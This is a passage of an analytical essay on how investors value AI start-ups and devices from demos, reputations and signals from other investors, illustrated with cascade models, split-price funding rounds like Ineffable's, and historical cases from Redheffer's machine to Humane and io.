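People who invest in funds could insist on more checking, but they usually agree to contracts that protect managers from claims over honest mistakes. Aran and Packin argue that this can be sensible because these investors spread their money across many companies and often several funds, and they want managers to act fast. Sequoia told investors in one of its funds that the fund's $150 million loss on FTX was offset by about $7.5 billion in realized and unrealized gains on other companies.

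FTX's employees and customers had no such protection. Some employees had moved to work there, and customers had trusted it with their savings. A fund and its investors can therefore reasonably choose to check little, while other people bear much of the harm. Aran and Packin still favour light regulation, such as voluntary standards, because they fear that compulsory checklists would discourage investment in unusual companies without catching much fraud.

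### "But we do check"

Many investors would deny that they pay without checking. Neumann, in *No, VCs Don't "Skip" Diligence*, says he knows no legitimate venture capitalist who skips due diligence. When a deal is moving fast, he says, a good firm has its partners and analysts work on it together and investigate what matters most. He admits that investors fear missing out, and that many early investors now care less about technical checks unless a company depends on advanced science or engineering.

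For many start-ups, that is a sensible priority. If a company wants to build a booking app for hairdressers, programmers can clearly build it, so the investor should worry about whether hairdressers will pay for it. A strong team can also develop another product if the first one fails. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 47% of firms named the team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, and only 13% named the product.

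But investors change their priorities when the technology is the main risk. Among healthcare investors in the same survey, 34% put the product first and 32% put the team first. An AI company whose value depends on a robot folding any shirt is more like a drug company than a booking app, because its main risk is whether the technology works. An investor could spend 100 hours checking the founders' references and the market without learning whether the robot can fold any shirt.

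AI may make some of the checking faster. Tech.eu's *Inside Startup Due Dil* (2026) describes a tool, built by a partner at an investment firm, that uses ten AI agents to verify founders' claims in about ten minutes. If such tools work, fewer investors will have to choose between checking a company's paperwork and keeping the deal. But the tools can't verify a closed-door demo unless the company gives them access to the product. Aran and Packin point out that engineers can now also use AI to produce a polished-looking product on their first day, which makes an early demo a weaker sign of progress than it used to be.

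Investors also protect themselves through contracts. Gompers and colleagues found that investors rarely compromise on board control or on their right to be paid before the founders if the company is sold cheaply. Being paid first helps only if there is money left, and Nate's shareholders apparently got nothing back.

Paying in stages can help more. Suppose the fund in the worked example pays $10 million now and has the right to invest the other $40 million at the same price once it knows the technology is real. It would spend $22 million on average instead of $50 million. Its expected gain would be $65.5 million, close to the $72.5 million from a perfect check, and the company wouldn't have to wait.

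A company that has just proved its technology will probably want a higher price for the second instalment. If the price rises by more than about two-thirds, the fund would have done better to pay the full $50 million at the start, so investors who expect prices to climb quickly have a reason to hurry. Staging also works only if the second payment depends on a real test. If the company can get the $40 million by performing another task it chose itself, the fund will know little more than it did when it paid the first $10 million.

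## How does a high valuation become evidence for the next investor?

An investor who can't test a product can still find out which funds have bought shares in the company and roughly what they paid. If those funds are good at their job, their decision to invest is evidence about the product. But some of them may also have been following other investors.

### Why a sensible investor may ignore her own doubts

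Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) explains how this goes wrong, as does *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both, people face the same decision one after another. Each has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew.

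Suppose a product has a 50% chance of being real, and each investor privately runs a check that is right 70% of the time. She invests if she thinks the product is probably real. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own check.

The first investor's check comes out well, so he buys. The second investor infers from his purchase that his check came out well. Hers does too, so she buys. If hers had come out badly, the two results would have cancelled out and she would have declined. The third investor can therefore infer that both earlier checks came out well. Her own comes out badly, which cancels one of the good results. The remaining good result leaves a 70% chance that the product is real, so she buys despite her own check.

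The fourth investor knows that the third would have bought whatever she found, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He is in the same position she was in, and he buys too. Later investors do the same, so a hundred investors end up backing the company based on only two checks.

Every one of them reasoned correctly, yet as a group they do badly. The queue starts once a pair of investors get the same result, and a sham fools both members of a pair 9% of the time, while both see through it 49% of the time. Pairs that disagree cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. The share of shams that everybody ends up buying is

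0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16%

If 21 investors had compared their results and gone with the majority, fewer than 3% of shams would have fooled them.

The example generously assumes that investors run separate checks. If the first two watched the same prepared demonstration, they have only one result between them. The third investor's bad result cancels it, and she should decline. But she would have to know that they watched the same demonstration, and she can't learn that from an announcement that lists two respected funds.

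Bikhchandani and his co-authors stress that cascades break easily because so little information supports them. If a newspaper published one bad result, as reliable as an investor's own check, the next investor with doubts would stay out. Nate failed to raise money after the 2022 exposé, which fits this explanation, but the exposé was so damaging that it might also have deterred investors who had checked the company thoroughly.

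The model is weak as an account of investing because everyone in it pays the same price. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that a price which moves with the evidence can prevent a simple cascade. Say the company is worth $100 million if the product is real and nothing if it isn't. After two good results, a fair price is about $84 million. The third investor, with her bad result, values the company at only $70 million, so she declines, and others learn something from her refusal.

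Start-ups fall somewhere in between. Within a funding round, followers usually accept the lead investor's price, so the simple model fits reasonably well. The price tends to rise between rounds, which should deter investors with doubts. But an investor who takes the higher price as further proof of quality won't be deterred, and will be counting the same two checks twice.

A company's valuation can rise without new investors relying on the previous one as evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the valuation of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, rose from $2.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $29.3 billion in November 2025. Programmers could use Cursor on their own code throughout that period, so new investors had plenty of evidence besides the previous valuation.

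### What the headline number leaves out

Later investors usually hear about a company's headline valuation, which values every share at the price of the newest ones. But the newest shares often carry rights that the others lack, such as being paid first if somebody buys the company cheaply.

Suppose an investor pays $20 million for a fifth of a company, with the right to be paid first. The headline valuation is $100 million. A buyer will eventually pay either $150 million or $10 million for the company, with equal probability. The investor would take her fifth of the higher price, $30 million, or all $10 million of the lower one, so on average she gets back the $20 million she paid.

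value of the whole company = 50% × $150 million + 50% × $10 million = $80 million

value of everyone else's shares = 50% × $120 million = $60 million

The headline valuation is therefore $20 million too high, even though the investor paid a fair price and nobody lied. It puts the founders' and staff's four-fifths of the company at $80 million, when their shares are worth $60 million.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2019), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, estimated the size of this effect for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used the companies' legal filings to value each class of share separately. Reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of fair value, and for 14 companies the gap was more than 100%. Ordinary shares, the kind employees usually get, were overvalued by 56%. By their estimates, 65 of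 the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

The rights that created the gap were common. About 30% of the unicorns had promised to pay recent investors before all other investors, 24% had given them a veto over listing on the stock market at a low price, and 15% had guaranteed them a return if the company listed. Square, a payments company, gave new investors such a guarantee when it raised money at a headline valuation of $6 billion in 2014. It listed the following year, and Stanford GSB (2017) gives its value just before the listing as $2.66 billion. Some of the drop may reflect a change in investors' mood, but the guarantee protected the 2014 investors against such a change.

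It would be a mistake to take 48% off today's AI valuations, because the direction of the error is more reliable than its size. The companies Gornall and Strebulaev studied predate the AI boom, the estimates depend on a model of how risky each company was, and founders can refuse to grant special rights when several funds are competing to invest.

### One company at two prices

A headline can also mislead when investors in what looks like one round paid very different prices. In April 2026, the London neolab Ineffable Intelligence announced raising $1.1 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, Cooley, gave a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion and called the round Europe's largest ever seed financing. The founder, David Silver, had spent more than a decade at Google DeepMind and is a pioneer of reinforcement learning,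 in which software learns by trial and error.

Forbes reviewed the company's filings that June. According to its article, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), Sequoia and others invested $11 million in the first tranche at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. About a month later, investors put in $1.1 billion in the second tranche at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion.

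If Ineffable issued no other shares, the sums are:

first tranche's stake = $11 million ÷ $66 million ≈ 16.7%

the same stake after the second tranche = 16.7% × ($4 billion ÷ $5.1 billion) ≈ 13.1%

second tranche's stake = $1.1 billion ÷ $5.1 billion ≈ 21.6%

All the money together therefore bought about 34.6% of the company:

blended valuation = $1.111 billion ÷ 34.6% ≈ $3.2 billion

Investors bought 38% of their shares in the first tranche, with 1% of their money. On paper, the $11 million from that tranche had become about $667 million, a 61-fold rise in the share price. Forbes reported a rise of more than 70-fold, apparently by comparing the two pre-money figures, but the first $11 million was already in the company before the second tranche.

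Lightspeed, Index Ventures and DST Global all invested at the $5.1 billion valuation, and a person familiar with the deal told Forbes that most of Sequoia's money went in at that price too. But a fund can invest nearly all its money at the high price and still pay a much lower average price if the rest went in cheaply. Suppose (these amounts are made up) the fund had invested $10 million in the first tranche and $200 million in the second. It would own about 15.8% of the company for $210 million, as if it had invested everything at a valuation of $1.3 billion. An outsider who reads that a famous fund co-led a round at $5.1 billion would think the fund was almost four times as optimistic as it was.

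Neither Sequoia nor Ineffable would comment to Forbes. Some of the buyers were spending public money. Muvija M of Reuters reported that the state-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million. A new government AI fund also invested, though the amount isn't clear. Forbes couldn't establish what valuation either investor had accepted.

Other AI companies have sold shares in the same way. StrictlyVC (2026) reports that Serval, which makes AI software for IT helpdesks, announced a $75 million round led by Sequoia at a $1 billion valuation. Days earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal, Sequoia had taken part in a deal that valued Serval at less than $400 million. At Aaru, which uses AI to simulate consumers for market research, the lead investor bought in at a $450 million valuation, while the headline valuation was again $1 billion. The gap was proportionally smaller at Baseten, which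 runs AI models for other companies. Forbes reports that it sold its two tranches at $11 billion and $13 billion.

In early June 2026, Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, called the practice the "sequoia scam". He wrote that he had seen about half a dozen such rounds in six months and that "everyone pretends they only did the higher valuation". He said founders then misled their employees and used the high figure to attract individual investors. He later said other top firms did it too.

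Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, replied that it had happened about five times in his seven years there. He said other investors offer a popular company several times what Sequoia is willing to pay. Sequoia therefore tries to "decouple the company-building relationship with our partner from the capital", so that it buys cheaply and works closely with the founders while others invest at the higher price.

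This is a reasonable explanation for the two prices. A founder might well sell a small stake cheaply to an adviser she values. But it doesn't address Foody's main complaint, that people conceal the lower price, and it is hard to reconcile with the Ineffable deal if Sequoia put most of its money in at the higher price. Foody isn't neutral, since Mercor competes with these companies for staff and capital. The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* describes Mercor asking investors for double the valuation it had set nine months earlier.

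Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by the Silicon Valley lawyer Louis Lehot, cites a count by Carta of 20 such deals in six to twelve months. That isn't many, though the pace was picking up in late 2025. Lehot thinks a higher second price is defensible if something important, such as a major contract, happened between the two sales. He also writes that a "well-timed product demo" can change an AI company's price within 72 hours. If so, a company could sell shares cheaply to its lead, hold a demonstration, and sell the rest at more than double the price. An investor in the second tranche would want to know whether the demonstration revealed anything the lead didn't already know.

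Large investors in a second tranche probably know about the first, because they can ask to see who owns the company. The people most likely to be misled are outside the deal, including employees, small investors and anyone who uses its valuation to price another company.

Forbes also describes something close to a cascade. The lead investor in the first tranche often helps to organise the whole round, and large technology companies take its name as a sign that the start-up is promising. Those companies reportedly care less about price, because much of their money comes back as orders for chips and cloud computing. Some of the funds that follow missed the chance to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic and don't want to repeat that. Others expect to resell their shares at a higher price, for which they need only a willing buyer. Any of these investors may buy without having an opinion on whether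 the research will work.

### Raising billions on a reputation

Ineffable doesn't appear to have needed a demonstration. One investor told Forbes that Silver had pitched the company in a half-hour video call, without slides or a written summary. He proposed building digital environments in which AI could learn without human data. The call left the investor's firm with many unanswered questions and did not convince it, but enough other investors were convinced.

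Many neolabs have raised money this way. *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the venture firm Leonis Capital, counts $94.3 billion invested in 119 neolabs since 2024. Only 16 of the 119 disclosed any revenue. A partner at another firm, Menlo Ventures, counted just over 63 neolabs and about $48 billion in May 2026, so the total depends heavily on what qualifies as a neolab. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) notes that some companies have raised billions without having a model.

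Four more neolabs raised or sought at least $1 billion each in the second half of the year or shortly before it. Jeff Bezos co-leads Prometheus, which wants to build AI that engineers physical products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation*). Flapping Airplanes hopes to train AI with much less data and computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Physical Intelligence makes AI for other companies' robots, and Dina (2026) summarises reports of its fundraising in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues, and *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced its first investment.

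| Company | Date in 2026 | Money | Valuation | What it had at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | June | $12 billion | $41 billion | 150 employees |
| Flapping Airplanes | October | $1 billion | $6 billion, four times January's | No product on sale |
| Physical Intelligence | October (talks) | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion | No revenue, but models that outside developers could try |
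| Discovery Loop | December | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed | 43 employees |

An announced investment total may include money that investors have only promised to pay in stages. Such a promise would show less confidence than paying the full amount upfront.

These rounds add to the doubt about whether demonstrations are what wins investors, since a founder's reputation can apparently raise billions without one.

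Reputation is also useful evidence, because anyone can look up what Dean and Silver have built, whereas only the guests can assess a closed-door demo. But a good record in a well-funded laboratory is only a partial guide to whether the next idea will work.

Dean's announcement lists more than 200 individual investors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who are among the people best placed to judge his plans. But if most of them invested because they admire Dean, their investments together amount to roughly one piece of evidence, which anyone who had read his papers already had. The investments would be much stronger evidence if the investors had separately examined the company's early results. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that the company has begun sharing such results with a small group of businesses. It also reports that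 Dean considers his staff at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but outsiders can't check that figure.

Investors may also think the founders are worth paying for even if the research fails, since a large company might pay well for the team. Radical Ventures, which co-led Discovery Loop's round, notes that a growing number of investors see elite AI researchers as an asset class, partly because they seem to offer protection against losses. Leonis Capital cites Inflection, Adept and Character as labs whose teams kept their value when the businesses struggled, but thinks this helps to justify only the lower valuations. Investors would not recover $41 billion by selling the services of 150 employees to a competitor.

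Valuing a neolab becomes difficult in the second funding round. Leonis Capital compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research before they sell anything. A biotech company's price moves when a drug passes or fails a clinical trial, and outsiders can compare one trial with another. Neolabs have no equivalent. Their prices respond to new hires, computing contracts, and internal test results that companies choose to show investors, which are another form of closed-door demo. Prices also respond to how fast earlier valuations rose, so investors' enthusiasm becomes part of the case for paying more.

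This process can stall. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had released a product. In late 2025 it reportedly sought a $50 billion valuation. Leonis Capital says the company never completed that round, so $12 billion remained the latest valuation at which it had raised money. News reports about the talks had still publicized a figure about four times as high, which no investor had agreed to pay.

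Physical Intelligence gave investors more evidence. On 13 October it let outside developers adapt its models and run them on their own robots, and Bloomberg's sources said this increased investors' interest. Those sources may have wanted the funding round to succeed. But the developers chose the tasks and the robots, and an investor could call a few of them to ask how the models performed.

### Does calling a company "AI" raise its price?

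If investors rely on signals instead of verifying claims, the term "AI" might also work as a signal. The evidence from private companies is mixed.

*AI Startups Keep Their Market Edge in Q3 2025* (2025), by Fenwick, a law firm that handles many start-up financings, found that investors valued AI companies at 20 times their revenue and other start-ups at 8 times. At those multiples, a company with $10 million in annual revenue would be worth $200 million if it were an AI company and $80 million if it were not. Fenwick attributes part of the gap to AI's larger share of very big deals, and found that the AI premium in Series A rounds had shrunk in most sectors since 2024. Investors may also have expected AI companies to grow faster, in which case the higher multiple would reflect that forecast, right or wrong, rather than the AI label.

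*Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* (2026) found no funding premium for AI startups. It used a dataset of 2,850 companies from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, and classified them as AI or non-AI by keywords such as "machine learning". The AI companies' last funding averaged $115 million and the others' $118 million. The difference remained negligible after adjusting for age, staff, market size and industry.

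These results are compatible because the second study measured how much money companies raised, not how much investors thought they were worth. If an AI company sells 10% of its shares for $20 million and a software company sells 20% for the same amount, the AI company's valuation is twice as high. The second study's dataset is also rather rough. It filled in missing values with medians, which can hide differences, and an average of more than $100 million suggests that it included few small start-ups.

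Revenue multiples aren't much use for neolabs in any case. In Leonis Capital's data, the French lab Mistral had about $400 million in annual revenue and the robotics company Skild AI had $30 million, yet both were valued at $14 billion, so investors were plainly pricing something other than current sales. Mistral's valuation was 35 times its revenue and Skild's was 467 times. Skild said in September that its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year, according to Dina, which would bring its multiple down to 140.

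Shares in listed companies trade every day, so their prices show what happens after the excitement. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, summarise a 2025 study in which Li compared how much American companies talked about AI with how many AI specialists they employed. Companies that talked more about AI tended to have higher returns around their earnings reports, but the amount of talk hardly predicted whether they would later hire AI staff. Over the following 180 trading days, only the companies with real AI work did better. Wen and Guo describe the pattern as a short-term premium followed by a reversal.

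They found something similar among companies listed in China between 2018 and mid-2025. They multiplied how often each company's reports mentioned AI by an exaggeration score that an AI model gave its investor slides, then compared the result with signs of actual investment, such as patents and the pay of technical staff. Shares of the companies that exaggerated most did unusually well for three to six months after disclosure and unusually badly from six to twelve months. Long-term investors, including social security funds, spotted the problem partly through company visits and reduced their holdings.

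The pattern resembles investors' behaviour when companies added ".com" to their names in the late 1990s. But the exaggeration scores depend partly on the judgment of the AI model that assigned them, and companies may talk most about AI when the whole sector is near a peak. The studies also examined what companies said about AI, not their demonstrations. For private companies, the main lesson may be that disappointment takes longer to show up. Investors who doubt a listed company can sell at any time, but a private company's headline valuation normally stays the same until somebody negotiates a new one. A disappointment that took a year to show up in China might therefore take several years to show up in a venture fund.

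### How a valuation can partly make itself true

A high valuation can improve a company, most clearly by helping it hire. Leonis Capital estimates that only a few thousand people could credibly lead the training of an advanced AI model, and their employers may offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to keep them. Offering a researcher $10 million in shares takes 0.2% of a company valued at $5.1 billion, but 2% of one valued at $500 million.

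A high valuation can attract good employees even if nobody outside the company has tested its technology, and hiring them then helps to justify the next increase. A founder told Fortune (2024) that every person he hired asked about the company's valuation, revenue and customers. An investor in the same article said that a low valuation can make it harder to convince recruits that their shares will gain value.

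Jaya Gupta of the venture firm Foundation Capital told Forbes that people who join a company after a funding round that sold shares at two prices may receive options to buy shares at close to the higher price. They would take more risk than the first investors for less of the gain. If the next round is at a lower price, the options could be worth nothing, and the company will struggle to keep the people it hired.

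A high valuation also helps a company pay for computing, because it can raise more money while selling less of itself. To raise $1 billion, a company would have to sell two-thirds of itself at a pre-money valuation of $500 million, but only a fifth at $4 billion. Dean says that three months after its launch, Discovery Loop was already running experiments on a scale comparable with that of much larger organisations. Chip makers have their own reasons to help such companies. Leonis Capital found that Nvidia held shares in 34 of the 119 neolabs it examined, more than any venture firm did.

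Suppose a lab has a 3% chance of becoming a $50 billion company if it raises $100 million, and a 6% chance if it raises $1.1 billion and can run far more experiments.

value with $100 million = 3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

value with $1.1 billion = 6% × $50 billion = $3 billion

In this example, investors' belief in the company has doubled its worth, but those who bought at $5.1 billion have still overpaid. The doubling also happens only if a lack of money was holding the research back. Magic Leap had plenty of money and still couldn't get its tiny projector to work well enough.

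## How did products sold on demonstrations fare in earlier booms?

In 1812, Charles Redheffer began charging people in Philadelphia to watch a machine that seemed to run forever without fuel. Weighted cars rose and fell on sloping tracks and appeared to turn a shaft. He also asked Pennsylvania for money to develop the machine, according to the University of Houston. Live Science's *Perpetual Motion Machines* dates the state inspectors' visit to 21 January 1813. They found the door locked and had to look through a window.

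American Heritage's *Why Won't They Work?* reports that Coleman Sellers, the young son of one of the inspectors, noticed that the cogs between Redheffer's machine and the shaft had worn on the wrong side, which meant that the shaft was driving the machine. His father had a mechanic build a copy with a hidden spring and showed it to Redheffer, who took it for real perpetual motion and tried to buy the boy out with a share of the profits. Later that year a similar machine, possibly Redheffer's own, appeared in New York. The steamboat pioneer Robert Fulton heard it running unevenly, as a hand-cranked machine does. He knocked away some boards, followed a hidden belt through the building and found an old man in a back room, cranking with one hand and eating bread with the other.

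The surveyor Ellicott called the supposed perpetual motion machine a deception six weeks before the inspection, in *Andrew Ellicott to John Vaughan, 1812 December 7*. Since perpetual motion is impossible, a sceptic only had to find the hidden drive. Later gadgets were harder to judge because engineers could build them. Investors had to guess how well they would work and how many people would buy them.

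### Five devices side by side

| Product | What people saw before it shipped | Money behind it | What shipped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segway, a self-balancing scooter | Private rides for investors | About $68 million from outside investors | A working scooter, for about $5,000 | About 6,000 sold in the first year, against hopes of 100,000 |
| iPhone | A live launch in January 2007, and a private demo for AT&T days earlier | Apple's own money | A working phone in June 2007 | One million sold in 74 days |
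| Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant | A stage demo in April 2023 | $230 million, all raised before the stage demo | A slow, unreliable pin in April 2024 | HP bought the software and patents for $116 million |
| Rabbit R1, a handheld assistant | A launch presentation in January 2024 | About $30 million | A device that worked with four services | About 100,000 sold, with few in daily use |
| io's AI device | A video that didn't show the device, in May 2025 | OpenAI bought the company for $6.5 billion | Nothing yet | Reports suggest a speaker in 2027 |

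These are famous cases, so they can't show how often demonstrations lead to good products. But the Segway and the iPhone both contradict the simpler idea that the more a company stages its demonstration, the worse the product will be.

### The Segway did what investors saw it do

Dean Kamen, an inventor who had made his fortune from medical devices, developed the Segway in secret in New Hampshire. It is a two-wheeled platform that moves forward when its rider leans forward. According to Slate's *This Is Going to Change the World* (2021), whose author had been the literary agent for a book about the project, Kamen sold the machine by putting visitors on it and waiting for them to start grinning. He then trotted alongside and told them it would change how cities worked.

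John Doerr, head of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, flew in for a ride in 2000. His firm then pledged $38 million for about 7.5% of the company:

post-money valuation = $38 million ÷ 7.5% ≈ $507 million

Kamen had already raised roughly $30 million elsewhere. Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, was rude about the design but wanted to invest $60 million. Kamen turned him down to keep control.

These rides were much better evidence about the machine than most demonstrations in this field. The investor steered, there was no hidden operator, and the finished Segway balanced just as the prototype had. But almost everyone grinned, including people who would never have paid $5,000 for one, so their grins were useless for predicting sales.

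Kamen could have found out by asking ordinary commuters, but he feared that Honda or Ford would copy the machine. His marketing staff couldn't do any research because they couldn't tell anybody what the product was, and nobody at the company had tested whether $5,000 was too much. When a founder says he has to protect an invention, investors may overlook that secrecy can also keep the company from learning what it needs to know.

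According to The New Atlantis' *America at 10 M.P.H*, Segway's financial director projected sales of $350 million for 2002, and managers thought they might sell 100,000 machines in the first year. They sold about 6,000, for around $30 million. In September 2003 the company recalled roughly that number because riders could fall when the battery ran low, according to the US product-safety regulator, CPSC (2003). A second recall three years later covered about 23,500 machines. The New York Sun's *Segway Recalls Scooters Due To Software Glitch* reported that these were all the Segways shipped so far.

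Segway had sold only 140,000 units by the time production ended in 2020, according to Fortune's *The Segway rolls into the sunset* (2020). Those sales took most of two decades, though the company had hoped to sell 100,000 in one year.

Famous supporters didn't make the forecasts any better. Time reported that Steve Jobs had compared the Segway's importance to the personal computer's, and that John Doerr thought it might be bigger than the internet. Both knew a lot about computers, but the Segway's success depended on pavements, prices and whether people felt silly riding one.

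### The iPhone barely worked

Apple's launch of the iPhone on 9 January 2007 was much more heavily staged. Macmillan's *The Moon Mission*, a chapter from a book by the journalist Fred Vogelstein, draws on the memories of Andy Grignon, the senior engineer for the phone's radios. Jobs had rehearsed for five days, but on the last day the phone was still dropping calls, freezing and shutting itself down. It usually crashed before the end of a song. It could send an email and then open a web page, but not in the reverse order.

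The engineers found by trial and error a fixed order of tasks that the phone could complete, which they called "the golden path". Jobs kept several phones on stage so that he could switch when one ran out of memory. AT&T, the network that would carry the phone, brought in a portable mast to strengthen the signal. The engineers also programmed the display to show five bars of reception whatever the real signal was, in case the radio crashed and restarted in front of the audience.

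In January 2007, only about a hundred iPhones existed, some with visible gaps around the screen, and Apple did not let the public touch one. The phone went on sale on 29 June, and Apple (2007) announced that it had sold the millionth one 74 days later. An investor who knew about the phone's condition in January might sensibly have bet against it.

The demonstration was weak evidence that Apple would ship a working iPhone. The phones on stage had known faults, such as too little memory and an unstable radio, and Apple had nearly six months to fix them. It had yet to set up a production line, but it had money and a record of shipping products such as the iPod. That record was a better reason to trust Apple than the demonstration was.

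Apple's customers also took little risk, because they could read reviews and try the phone in a shop before paying. AT&T took more. It gave Apple complete control over the phone's design and marketing in exchange for exclusive American rights, and its top mobile executives saw only a limited private demonstration, days before the launch.

The product with the honest test rides flopped commercially, while the one with the carefully managed show became one of the most successful products ever sold. Staging makes a demonstration less informative, but it doesn't mean the product is bad. An investor who learns that a demonstration followed a golden path should mostly ignore it and rely on what else she knows about the company.

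### Humane and Rabbit

Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno left Apple and founded Humane to replace the smartphone with a pin worn on the chest. The wearer would talk to the pin, and it would project text onto her palm. When Humane raised $100 million in March 2023, Mathews (2023) quoted a supporter in Fortune, who called the company "a bet we're willing to take". The supporter liked the mission and the experienced team, and also mentioned "a really great group of investors and strategics around them". The mention of other investors sounds like proxy due diligence, though one remark doesn't show how much anyone had checked.

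Chaudhri first demonstrated the device in public the following month, at a TED conference. He took a call from Bongiorno, his wife, by touching controls that the pin projected onto his hand. Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the presentation was happening in real time, and that the company had already raised more than $230 million. The public demonstration therefore can't have persuaded those who had already invested, although a private one might have.

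In November 2023, Humane released a launch video in which its pin wrongly said that the best places to see the next total solar eclipse were Australia and East Timor. The eclipse was due to cross North America. By the earlier arithmetic, investors should have worried considerably about a failure on a task that the company chose and filmed itself, but they had already invested before the video came out.

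Customers received Humane's AI Pin in April 2024. *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* (Nolan, 2025) reported that it cost $700 plus $24 a month, and that the reviewer Marques Brownlee called it one of the worst products he had ever reviewed. He found it slow and unreliable, with a terrible battery, and no better than a phone at anything. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell* reported from leaked documents that Humane had sold around 10,000 pins and that customers had returned 3,000 of them. The company had hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year.

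Humane looked for a buyer at between $750 million and $1 billion (The Decoder, 2025). In February 2025 it accepted $116 million from HP, which didn't want the pin. HP's announcement lists the software platform, technical staff and more than 300 patents and patent applications as what it was acquiring (HP, 2025). Humane switched off its servers ten days later, so the pins that customers had bought stopped working properly.

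The sale is also a test of the idea that a good team protects investors if the product fails. The price was

$116 million ÷ $230 million ≈ 50%

of the money raised. That is the most investors could have recovered as a group, before debts and fees. This is much better than nothing, but it falls well short of protection against losses.

In January 2024, Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, presented the R1, a $199 handheld with a "large action model" that he said could operate apps for its owner. In the presentation he used it to order a pizza and plan a holiday. Rabbit had raised about $30 million by then, and it took thousands of orders on the first day from people who had only seen the presentation. When the R1 arrived that spring, it worked with only four outside services (Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney), and reviewers found it unreliable even with those.

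Lyu later admitted launching early to get ahead of larger companies. In September 2024 he reportedly said that about 5,000 people used the R1 each day, out of some 100,000 devices sold. Rabbit kept adding features, including one that let owners teach the device new tasks, but Riley describes the R1 as another AI gadget that struggled to find a market. R1 buyers lost less than Humane's customers because the R1 had no subscription and they could keep using it.

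### Buying io before anyone saw a product

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying io, a hardware company co-founded by Jony Ive, who had led the design of the iPhone. Ive appeared in a video about the deal with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman said he had taken a prototype home and called it the coolest piece of technology the world would ever have seen, but the video didn't show it. Lovejoy (2025), in *The io device is mysterious and important*, considered the video a strong candidate for the "most frustrating video of the year".

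TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) puts the price of io at $6.5 billion. The company had about 55 employees, so OpenAI valued it at around $118 million per employee, slightly more than HP paid for the parts of Humane it bought. OpenAI already owned 23% of io and paid for the rest with about $5 billion of its own shares. That was 1.7% of OpenAI at its $300 billion valuation at the time, another example of a high valuation making an expensive purchase affordable.

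Altman could judge the prototype better than an outside investor could, because he could keep it and use it however he liked. But he was also the buyer, and had put his own money into Humane. The public had to rely on his enthusiasm and Ive's record. A month later, an io executive told a court in a trademark case that the prototype was at least a year from sale and its design wasn't final.

In February 2026, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report that the first product would be a speaker, due in early 2027, and that a lamp was also in development. Constantin's *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026) summarised a July Bloomberg report that the speaker would have a battery and parts that move on their own. By August, Bloomberg described a doughnut-shaped device costing more than $300. Free Press Journal's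 *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* still gives 2027 as a possible launch date and mentions a legal dispute with Apple.

OpenAI bought a team and a design project, and it hasn't missed a launch date that it promised customers, so it would be unfair to call the speaker vaporware. Outsiders know little about it so far beyond its rough shape, but if it is good, the purchase may look clever, as backing the iPhone would have.

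### A new name and a higher share price

During the dot-com boom, some companies raised their value without demonstrating anything. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 listed American companies that switched to internet-style names between June 1998 and July 1999, for instance by adding ".com". The companies' abnormal return, the part of the change in share price not explained by the market as a whole, averaged about 74% over the ten days around the announcement.

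At that rate, a company worth $20 million would have gained almost $15 million by changing its name. Companies with little or no internet business gained about as much as those with real internet businesses. If investors had been responding to real changes of plan that came with the new names, the companies with internet businesses to build on should have gained more.

The gains didn't reverse in the months the researchers could observe, but their sample ended well before internet shares collapsed in 2000. *Managerial Actions in Response to a Market Downturn* (2005), a follow-up by Cooper, Rau and three colleagues, looked at companies that dropped their internet names after the collapse. Their shares rose too, with abnormal returns of about 64% over 60 days. Investors apparently paid more for shares when a company changed its name to suit the fashion, whether that meant adding ".com" or removing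 it.

Many of these companies were tiny, and a few eager buyers can sharply move the price of a small, rarely traded share. A venture fund that negotiates for weeks over a $50 million stake should be harder to impress. Even so, the study is useful for thinking about demonstrations because it separates the effect of being associated with an exciting technology from any evidence that the company has it. An AI demonstration supplies both, so if a company's valuation jumps afterwards, some of the increase may have come from reminding investors that the company does AI.

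### Announcing early to keep rivals out

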